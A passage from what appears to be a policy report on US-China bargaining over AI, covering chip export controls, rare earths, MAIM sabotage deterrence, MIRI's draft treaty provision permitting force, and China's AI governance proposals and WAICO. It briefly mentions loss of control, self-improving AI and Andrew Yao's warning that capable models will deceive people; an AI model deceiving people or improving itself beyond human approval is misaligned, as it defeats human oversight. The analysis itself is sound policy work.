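| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 1.7 times |

The last column roughly measures American leverage by showing how much China's access to computing power depends on Washington's choice. Rapid growth in Chinese production would halve this figure by 2030. American leverage could increase for a few years if Huawei struggles, which is a reason for Washington to wait. But Huawei might succeed, and the AI models that the deal is supposed to prevent might be built while Washington waits.

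The new rule does make American threats more believable. RANE notes that during Trump's first term, the Commerce Department delayed new restrictions on Huawei to protect trade talks. This time, the government published a major restriction days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. It also put Megaspeed, the Singapore company with missing Nvidia chips, on the Entity List on 23 November. Rhodium Group adds that the listing came only after months of delay, during which officials reportedly paused their investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted them.

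The rule's effect will depend on how it is enforced. Rhodium Group expects a muddled compromise between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who influences Trump will keep Washington from fully committing to either. By the logic of the bargaining example, that would be the worst policy, because it would leave enough pressure to drive China towards self-reliance without enough certainty to make it sign an agreement.

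### What China can withhold

China's best counter-threat is its control of rare earths, which it has already used successfully. In September 2025, Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China responded the next month with broad new restrictions on rare earths. The two sides suspended these measures at a summit in South Korea on 30 October, about a month after the American rule took effect (TBPN Digest, *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze*, 2025).

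The swap shows that the two governments can quickly trade one control for another when both are hurting. It was much easier than a pacing deal would be, because each side could see whether the other's shipments had resumed, whereas neither can easily see whether the other has stopped a secret training run.

The prospect of Chinese retaliation weakens an American threat to tighten export controls, because carrying out the threat would then harm the United States. In the bargaining example, tighter controls raise the value of the race to the United States from 40 to 70, a gain of 30. If the United States expected to lose more than 30 from a cut in rare earth supplies, it would prefer to leave the controls as they are, and China would know that.

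American negotiators also want many other things from China. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes an administration preoccupied with TikTok, critical minerals and soybean exports. If Washington relaxes chip controls in exchange for soybean purchases or magnets, it can't offer the same concession again for limits on AI.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed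 technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

These controls give Beijing much less leverage than rare earths do. American companies can't easily replace Chinese magnets, but they have better models than China's, and the draft exempts most of the open models that foreigners already use. A stricter version could even help a compute regime. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and if China stopped publishing its most capable models, dangerous AI would be harder for everyone else to obtain. American negotiators might do better to encourage that part of the policy than to demand its repeal.

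### What Washington could offer

Some people would keep chips out of the negotiations altogether. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips" and that safety talks should stay separate from the economic contest. She points out that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that such talks could become another attempt at containment. There is also a practical reason to agree with her. If China accepts a limit only to get foreign chips, it has little reason to keep to it once it can make enough chips itself.

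This is a strong argument for keeping hotlines and the exchange of safety research outside any bargain, because both countries benefit from them. It is weaker for a cap on training, because China would be giving up a chance to catch up and, without some benefit in return, would probably agree only if it were very frightened of AI. Offering chips in exchange for limits could also get inspectors into Chinese data centres while fear of AI was still growing. By the time China no longer needed the chips, it might want the limits for their own sake.

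Others favour pressure with few concessions. The Council on Foreign Relations published an argument for a narrow dialogue backed by maximum pressure. Its author doubts that Beijing would make or keep strong commitments on AI safety, which is a good reason to insist on verification. But if Washington never offers to reduce the pressure, China has no more reason to sign an agreement than it does under Amodei's plan.

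Bauschard (2026) also suggests in *The Race to What?* that China might do something more dangerous than refuse a deal if the United States were about to gain the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

Others want the United States to sell chips to China freely. Phil Kerpen, an American free-market campaigner, compares export controls to sanctions that the United States imposes on itself. Jensen Huang and others argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American ones. If they are right, selling chips now would give the United States leverage later, though it could not take back chips China had already installed.

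Rented computing power would be better to trade than exported chips because Washington could withdraw it. Cloud companies can also record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The United States could license Chinese companies to rent from approved data centres if China accepted a training cap and inspections at home. China would lose access within hours if it broke the deal, but would still have its own chips and factories if the United States did. The November rule has already created the licences this offer would need.

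China would have reasons to hesitate, since its developers would have to run valuable work on machines that American companies controlled, and a later president could cancel the licences for reasons unrelated to AI. Beijing would probably ask for contracts of several years, data centres in a third country, or an agreement that China would restrict rare earths only if Washington cut off the access first. Such an agreement would use China's strongest counter-threat to discourage Washington from breaking the deal.

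## Threats of sabotage and force

Sabotage and force are the last of the four ways to keep China from building superintelligence. MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described a blunt version in TIME magazine in 2023, in which countries would agree to halt frontier AI development and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if someone outside the agreement continued. Two later proposals are more detailed. In one, rival powers deter each other without needing a treaty. The other, Article XII of the MIRI draft, makes the use of force part of an agreement.

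### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Other powers would disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would hold back. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

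A state would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether harsher steps are needed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that something like this already exists. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

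Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, and estimates three probabilities:

- 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
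- 60% that, if so, China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
- 60% that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these together gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes, since 80% for each step would give 51% and 50% would give 12.5%.

Delaney's choice of roles shows a problem with using MAIM to bring China into a compute regime. Each country can threaten the other, but China has more reason to do so while American companies lead. The United States would have most reason to threaten China if American companies had stopped and Chinese ones had not, which is the situation Article XII is meant for.

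### What Article XII permits

Under Article XII, a member government may act on credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a member, a country that never joined or one that has withdrawn. Except in an emergency, the government should first try sanctions and diplomacy. After that it may sabotage the project, seize chips or use military force.

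Scher and colleagues require that the action be necessary and proportionate, and that it not be a pretext for conquest or regime change. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or to retaliate.

The threshold for an attack is lower than it first appears, because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A Chinese company that secretly repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1 would exceed the cap and fall under this presumption, even though R1 is almost two years old and widely available. Bombing the company's data centre would clearly be disproportionate, but the attacking government would be the first to judge whether it was.

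Article XII lets a member act without the Executive Council's permission, and the Council reviews each action only after it has begun, so China could not use its veto to prevent an attack by the United States. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding that their own attack was unjustified. The review could still restrain an attack by a third country.

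The legal basis is also weak. The UN Charter allows a country to use force with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. China could veto any authorisation against itself. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the threat from superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. But a training run isn't an armed attack, and it would be hard to show that a project months from completion posed an imminent threat.

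If China had signed the agreement, the United States could argue that China had consented to such actions. Lawyers would dispute whether a state can consent to force in advance, especially since the UN Charter overrides other treaties. The United States could not make this argument if China had never signed, so Article XII has the least legal support in the situation where coercion would matter most.

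Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change. RAND researchers had criticised threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits a bid for total dominance, which a rival could treat as an act of war. Their moral argument is reasonable, but it would not change the law until governments widely accepted it.

Scher and colleagues defend Article XII on more practical grounds. They argue that states will act against a mortal threat whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write down when force is acceptable and how it must end. Clear rules might prevent some mistakes. The promise not to retaliate is much less convincing, because a nuclear power would have to tolerate an attack on its own territory.

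### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

A threat of sabotage can work only if the government making it can see the project, tell when it has crossed a line, stop it, and convince the other side that it would act. Satellites can find a large data centre, but a government would need inspectors, informers or access to the company's computers to learn whether the company was training a dangerous model there.

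Delaney thinks China could follow American projects closely because its spies are capable and American AI companies are poorly protected. For the balance to be stable, the United States would also have to see into Chinese projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage the other.

Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to avoid the highest level of security, so that rivals can watch their work and disrupt it without using missiles. But foreign spies who can watch a model's development may also be able to steal the model, so the United States would have to risk its technological lead to make deterrence more stable.

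MIRI finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening something else until the rival opened its data centres. MIRI describes this approach as unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

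Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want governments to reduce the danger by discussing their red lines, agreeing on steps of escalation and verifying each other's work. These measures would help, and without them MAIM is mostly a description of how a war might start. But they require much of the same cooperation as a verified deal.

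The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this line comes very late and that a recursion might lead to superintelligence before anyone could react. Companies could also approach the line gradually by handing slightly more of their research to AIs each month, with no single step that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

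They add that a red line doesn't have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. This shows that uncertainty about the response can deter attacks. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas China and the United States might disagree about whether a recursion had even begun.

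In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr doubts there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, the two countries may never face the sudden loss of power that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. This disagreement matters more than any detail of MAIM, because a state that expects gradual change can wait and catch up.

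MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The MIRI draft does this with its training cap and its rule on clusters, which inspectors could at least measure. But a small violation of an early limit poses little immediate danger, so a threat to go to war over it is harder to believe. Sanctions would be a more credible first response, as Article XII provides.

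### How much sabotage would be enough

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined project. Developers can return to a saved version of a model, replace damaged equipment and spread their work among several sites. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly. MIRI concedes that the sample is small.

MAIM's supporters may be satisfied with delay. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off superintelligence for some years while governments build a more verifiable system. They argue that even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But RAND researchers object that giving up an AI project leaves a country about as badly off as having it sabotaged, so a government has little reason to stop voluntarily.

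The bargaining example shows when this objection holds. In this version, winning is still worth 100, losing 0 and a deal 50, but a country is sure to win unless it is sabotaged, and racing lowers its payoff by 10 whether it wins or loses. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, racing is worth 90 − 100*p*. The table shows how high *p* must be before the country prefers to stop.

| Threat | If only this country stops | If both countries stop |
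|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of the AI project | Above 90% | Above 40% |
| Sabotage, plus other attacks that cost the country 50 | Above 40% | Any chance is enough |

If a country that stops will lose the race anyway, the threat of sabotage alone will persuade it to stop only if the sabotage has at least a 90% chance of success. Threatening wider attacks lowers the required chance to 40%. Offering to stop too lowers it by the same amount, with much less risk of war. A threat of sabotage is therefore most useful in support of a mutual halt, and much weaker as a way to make China stop while American companies continue.

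### Threatening a nuclear power

China has several hundred nuclear warheads and missiles that can reach the United States. An American president who considered attacking Chinese data centres would have to weigh uncertain intelligence about an AI project against the possible loss of American cities. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, but any surviving sites could keep operating, and the attacked country would have a strong reason to speed up its AI work.

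Covert sabotage is easier to threaten because it is less likely to start a war, but it may become harder to carry out as companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. Both governments would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a major war.

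A president who believed that a Chinese project would kill everyone might accept that risk. But Beijing would find it hard to believe that Washington feared this while American companies were building the same thing. It might more readily believe that Washington would attack to avoid Chinese domination, but then it would have reason to fear American domination if it stopped its own project. The United States could make its fear of extinction more convincing by halting its own development first.

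China would face similar doubts if it made the threat. Delaney notes that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might think it was bluffing. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, suggests that gradual escalation could show a government was serious, but the other side might retaliate at each step instead of backing down.

During the Cold War, neither superpower gained by striking first, because enough of the other's nuclear weapons would survive to destroy the attacker's cities. Under MAIM, the AI project is exposed to attack, so a rival that thinks the project is nearly finished gains by striking first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

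Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and say it should not be judged by the rules of nuclear retaliation. According to their summary, Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney had argued that MAIM lacked a reliable way to retaliate or identify attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it needs neither, because anonymous sabotage can still stop a project. That answers the objection about identifying attackers, but anonymous attacks could also lead a government to blame the wrong country.

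The threat could even speed up the race. Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to prevent the attack. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the advantage of being first could push governments to deploy an unsafe system.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both improve their intelligence and protect themselves. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over racing or trying to limit the pace of AI. Their approach might reduce the risk of war, but it would leave both countries free to build superintelligence.

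The threat of sabotage could also make a later agreement harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of America's AI infrastructure so that an enemy cannot destroy it. If China did the same, inspectors would have many more places to search. Supporters of a compute regime therefore have reason to discourage hidden sites, as do supporters of MAIM, who want data centres to remain vulnerable.

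### Iraq, Iran and China's own bomb

Scher and colleagues cite three modern precedents for using force or sabotage to prevent a country from acquiring dangerous weapons. In all three, the target country had no nuclear weapons.

| Target | What happened | Why China is different |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1998 | After disputes over UN weapons inspections, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox | Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War and was under UN sanctions |
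| Iran, around 2010 | Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many uranium centrifuges | Iran could not threaten either country with nuclear weapons |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel bombed nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later | Iran retaliated with missiles, but had no nuclear weapons |

The results do not suggest that force can permanently stop a programme. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran continued to enrich uranium. After Desert Fox, UN weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until 2002. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the June 2025 strikes. An attack on Chinese data centres could likewise end the inspections that the United States would need to find any surviving projects.

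*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds the examples of Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against North Korea's. Germany was a great power without nuclear weapons, and the Allies were already at war with it. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, is not a great power, and the cyber operations did not stop its programme.

The most relevant historical case is China itself. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action in 1963, but Moscow showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb the next month.

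In 1969, during border clashes with China, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack its nuclear sites. China, which by then had a small nuclear arsenal, agreed to border talks that autumn but kept its nuclear programme. The threat probably helped persuade China to talk, which supports using pressure to start negotiations. But the episode gives little reason to think that a great power would abandon a technology it considered vital.

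### What Beijing might conclude

The debate over MAIM has mostly been among Western researchers, who infer Chinese views from outside. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official thinking in China describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that current approaches to AI will lead to superintelligence. If these accounts are right, Beijing may not yet see an American AI project as something it must stop.

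China's foreign ministry condemned the preventive American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a serious violation of the UN Charter and stressed that the sites were under IAEA safeguards. If China signed Article XII, it would accept a right to attack that it has publicly rejected, although it would gain the same right against the United States.

China also has a long-standing policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Taken literally, this would rule out nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack on its data centres. But an American president could not safely rely on that policy in a war, especially if the attack also damaged military systems or seemed to threaten China's nuclear forces.

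If the Chinese government doubted that superintelligence was close, it would probably see a threat to its data centres as an attack on its economy. It could respond by hiding and scattering its chips before any agreement began, which would give Washington less reason to trust China's declaration of its chips.

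## China's official proposals for global AI governance

Since 2023, China has published a series of documents on how it thinks AI should be governed. They are the best public guide to the kind of agreement it might join without being threatened. None of its international proposals includes a limit on computing power, and in the most detailed one, China asks governments to build more.

### The 2023 Initiative

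President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road summit on 17 and 18 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). In the same week, the United States extended its chip controls to the A800 and H800, which made the Initiative's passage on trade immediately relevant.

In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China argues that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for foreign sanctions and export controls. The text doesn't mention chips or data centres.

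On safety, China asks governments to set up a system for testing AI according to its risk. It says developers should build AI that others can review, monitor and trace, and should ensure that it "always remains under human control". The proposals set no threshold, deadline or penalty. Under them, governments would decide by consensus and respect differences in one another's policies, so none would have to accept a rule it disliked. China also supports discussions at the UN about creating an international institution to govern AI, but does not specify the institution's powers.

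### The 2025 Action Plan

The ministry published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI. China asks governments to build computing power and data centres faster, "reduce and remove technology barriers", and help developing countries use AI. The plan's only reference to chips is a recommendation to promote low-power ones.

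The language on exports is milder than in 2023 and does not mention coercive measures. The language on human control is also weaker, because it calls for AI to be safe and controllable but does not repeat the demand that AI always remain under human control. China asks governments to assess risks promptly, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses.

China's proposals would make the UN the "main channel" for cooperation on AI governance. China endorses two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These bodies can advise and discuss, but they cannot stop anyone from training a model.

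A year later, China's economic planning agency and other departments issued another plan for international cooperation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists better access to computing power among the plan's aims, along with more data and open-source development.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. Representatives of 29 countries, including Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Chinese state television reported that eight more countries, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania,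 signed at the end of July. The United States is not a member.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members. His remarks, carried by Xinhua, also show that China is still setting up the organisation.

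WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. Its first priority will be training and technical help for developing countries. Official accounts of the signing and ratification describe AI safety only in general terms and don't mention loss of control, chips or export restrictions.

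WAICO's members will treat one another as sovereign equals and decide matters through consultation. Xinhua reported that joining would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. An agreement to limit computing power would consist mainly of constraints, so its proponents would have to persuade members that those constraints were necessary. Members joined WAICO for technology and training, and many would probably resist if Beijing later asked them to accept inspectors.

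### Three versions of a safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework, by contrast, mainly advises Chinese developers, regulators and users. A national cybersecurity standards committee has issued a new version each September since 2024, most recently under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as a way to implement the 2023 Initiative.

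The first version, available in English as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), categorizes risks and proposes technical measures for each. It treats computing facilities as something to protect rather than limit. It also counts foreign export restrictions as a risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips, software and tools. By that standard, a coalition of chip suppliers restricting exports would make AI less safe. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this version to a declaration of principles, though the framework did include the extreme scenario of AI developing self-awareness beyond human control.

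Version 2.0 introduced different measures for different levels of risk (Science and Technology Daily, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, 2025). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. The second concern is notable because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models.

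The committee released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, the same day that the foreign ministry rebuked Amodei for "fearmongering". Its preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance about whether its development will outrun human foresight and control. The Americans Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a red line against a similar process, "intelligence recursion", but they would back it with the threat of sabotage.

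One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control. But the framework also makes promoting innovation the first priority, and its preface doesn't explain what a developer should do if a model begins to improve itself too quickly.

The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. An expert interviewed in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. An official from the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre admits that China urgently needs regular expert testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards.

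### Where these positions fit a compute regime

The table compares China's main positions with the kinds of compute regime that Western authors have proposed.

| China's position | What a regime could build on | What the texts leave open | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights to develop AI | The same rules for every country | Whether equal rights permit equal limits | A stock freeze that preserves unequal totals |
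| No technological barriers | Free trade in chips between members | Restrictions that many governments agree on | Supplier coalitions and export leverage |
| A central role for the UN | An international institution to govern AI | The institution's powers | A council of only two governments |
| Help for poorer states | Shared computing power and AI services | Conditions on their use | More chips in more places, and open model weights |
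| National sovereignty | AI that others can review, monitor and trace | Foreign inspections | A right to sabotage or attack another country's projects |

A single training cap is the easiest limit to reconcile with equal rights. The 2023 Initiative also asks for "equal rules", and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be the same in every country. A stock freeze would give each country a different limit, so it provokes the complaint about permanent inferiority.

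Another difficulty with the MIRI draft is that the United States and China would initially run its Executive Council alone. Brazil or Indonesia could object by citing China's own demand for wide participation. This might not embarrass China much, since it already has a veto in the UN Security Council and a privileged status under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it would have to explain to WAICO's members why it had called for equal rights and then agreed to share control with only the United States.

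China objects specifically to unilateral barriers, and it has voted for UN sanctions that ban the sale of many goods to North Korea. Beijing could therefore accept restrictions on chip sales to countries outside a compute regime if the UN or a widely supported treaty authorised them. The Initiative's condemnation of exclusive groups would apply to a coalition of American allies that withheld chips from China, even if the coalition called itself multilateral.

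The AI export restrictions that China proposed in October 2026 also weaken its argument against foreign restrictions. They are partly meant to prevent misuse, and if China may restrict technology for that reason, it can't easily claim that every foreign restriction is illegitimate. American officials could use this to move the discussion from whether governments may restrict AI exports to who decides when the danger is serious enough.

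Negotiating a compute regime at the UN would be slow, especially if every member had to agree. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it between themselves in the 1960s, then brought it to other countries, which obtained some changes before the UN General Assembly endorsed it. China and the United States could do the same with a training cap. China has shown some flexibility about the UN by founding WAICO, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as operating outside the UN system.

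Helping poorer countries conflicts with compute limits mainly because it puts chips in more places. If China gave each of WAICO's 37 other members 1,000 H100-equivalents, it would use about 2% of the stock ChinaTalk estimates it has. But each cluster could reach the MIRI cap in about 12 days, so inspectors would have 37 more sites to monitor. O'Keefe's proposal for sharing AI's benefits would be a compromise, because members could use models in monitored data centres without owning the chips. This would meet the practical need, though some governments would reasonably want machines that nobody abroad could switch off.

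Open-source AI is harder to reconcile with a compute regime. China has called since 2023 for making AI technology publicly available, while a compute regime would try to keep the most dangerous models out of circulation. The Action Plan may allow for both, because it supports the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources. China could continue publishing models below an agreed level of capability and treat those above it as sensitive.

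China's texts are much less useful for inspections. The Action Plan supports "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, under which one country accepts another's test results. That could spare companies duplicate tests, but it depends on trusting the country that did the testing, whereas inspections are useful because they don't require rivals to trust each other. Version 3.0's system of third-party checks would become much more relevant if Beijing let foreign experts take part, even at one civilian laboratory.

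The Action Plan proposes a unified standard for computing power, presumably to help data centres work together. The standard might also be useful for a baseline inventory, which would need one because a national total is ambiguous unless everyone counts operations at the same precision. The plan's proposed energy standards could help too. A data centre that has to report its efficiency must measure its electricity use, and inspectors could compare that figure with the number of chips it declared. Beijing could agree to both proposals without accepting any limit on AI, so they would be sensible subjects for early technical talks.

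### Safety, influence or both

People who think these documents are sincere can point to how often Chinese leaders raise the subject. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements made since 2023. That year, China's UN ambassador wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2026, Xi called for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

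MIRI favours an international halt and has chosen the most encouraging remarks, but none of the officials it quotes proposes limiting the size of training runs or the number of chips. A stop button also doesn't require a compute regime, since a government could want such a button for its own models and still refuse foreign inspection.

Others see WAICO mainly as a bid for influence. Caixin Global interprets it as a sign that Beijing wants to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes the original proposal as a challenge to American influence over AI rules. By offering training, models and a say in AI governance, China could win customers for its companies and votes for its standards. Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members, also have a reason to want another supplier,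 because the American rule of November 2026 requires licences to export advanced chips to them.

This interpretation explains WAICO's priorities well, but not why a standards committee would warn Chinese developers about self-improving AI. Few governments in the developing world choose a technology partner for its views on self-improvement. Domestic rules are better evidence of China's intent, since China has less to gain from impressing foreigners with them.

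China has regulated AI at home more actively than the United States has. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment notes in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* explains that regulators then focused on generative AI, requiring companies to file their models and follow rules on content and data. In May 2026 they turned to AI agents, which Wang describes as a shift from what AI says to what it does.

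These rules show that Beijing can make its companies register models and submit to tests. They are weaker evidence of concern about superintelligence, because a government that censors the internet would want to control chatbots anyway. The 2023 generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that trains a model for its own research does not have to register it under them, however many FLOP the training uses. A compute regime needs to require registration before training begins, with no exemption for secret projects.

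China also keeps encouraging companies to use AI as widely as possible. Its latest Five-Year Plan makes this a main development strategy, and local governments attract AI businesses with funding and cheaper rent. The analyst Lian Jye Su calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk. But the researcher Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Su and Wagner can both be right if Beijing fears loss of control but considers falling behind the more immediate danger.

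Several Chinese scientists go much further than their government. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead the China AI Safety & Development Association, which MIRI describes as China's AI safety institute.

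In March 2024, Yao and other Chinese scientists met foreign colleagues, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. They agreed in a joint statement that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. At a later meeting in Venice, participants called for research into ways for states to check one another's claims about AI safety.

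This is far closer to a compute regime than any official Chinese proposal, and it came from a meeting in Beijing. Such scientists can explain the danger to officials and help design the checks, but they cannot commit the Chinese government to anything. Version 3.0's warning about self-improving AI suggests that officials now share some of their concerns. The most persuasive next step would be a Chinese law requiring companies to register large training runs in advance, including those for internal research. China could pass it without waiting for the United States, and it would show that the government was willing to place some limits on its own developers for safety.

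## How China answered US calls to slow down, and what the 2026 summits agreed

In 2026 the Chinese government had two opportunities to go further than its standing proposals. In September the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development, and between May and November Xi Jinping met Donald Trump three times. Chinese officials criticised the calls and made no counter-offer. The meetings produced an AI dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and some spoken assurances, but neither government announced any inspections or any limits on chips or training. This was only a limited test of China's willingness to accept limits, because Trump didn't want them either.

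### What the two ministries said

Amodei's first essay appeared on Saturday, 12 September, and by Monday two Chinese ministries had replied. Stan, citing the Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony". The ministry handles disputes over export controls, so it had an obvious reason to object to Amodei's call for Washington to keep chips from China. But as Stan points out, it treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The day before, Trump had likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" and said that the United States should stay in the lead, as Chen reports.

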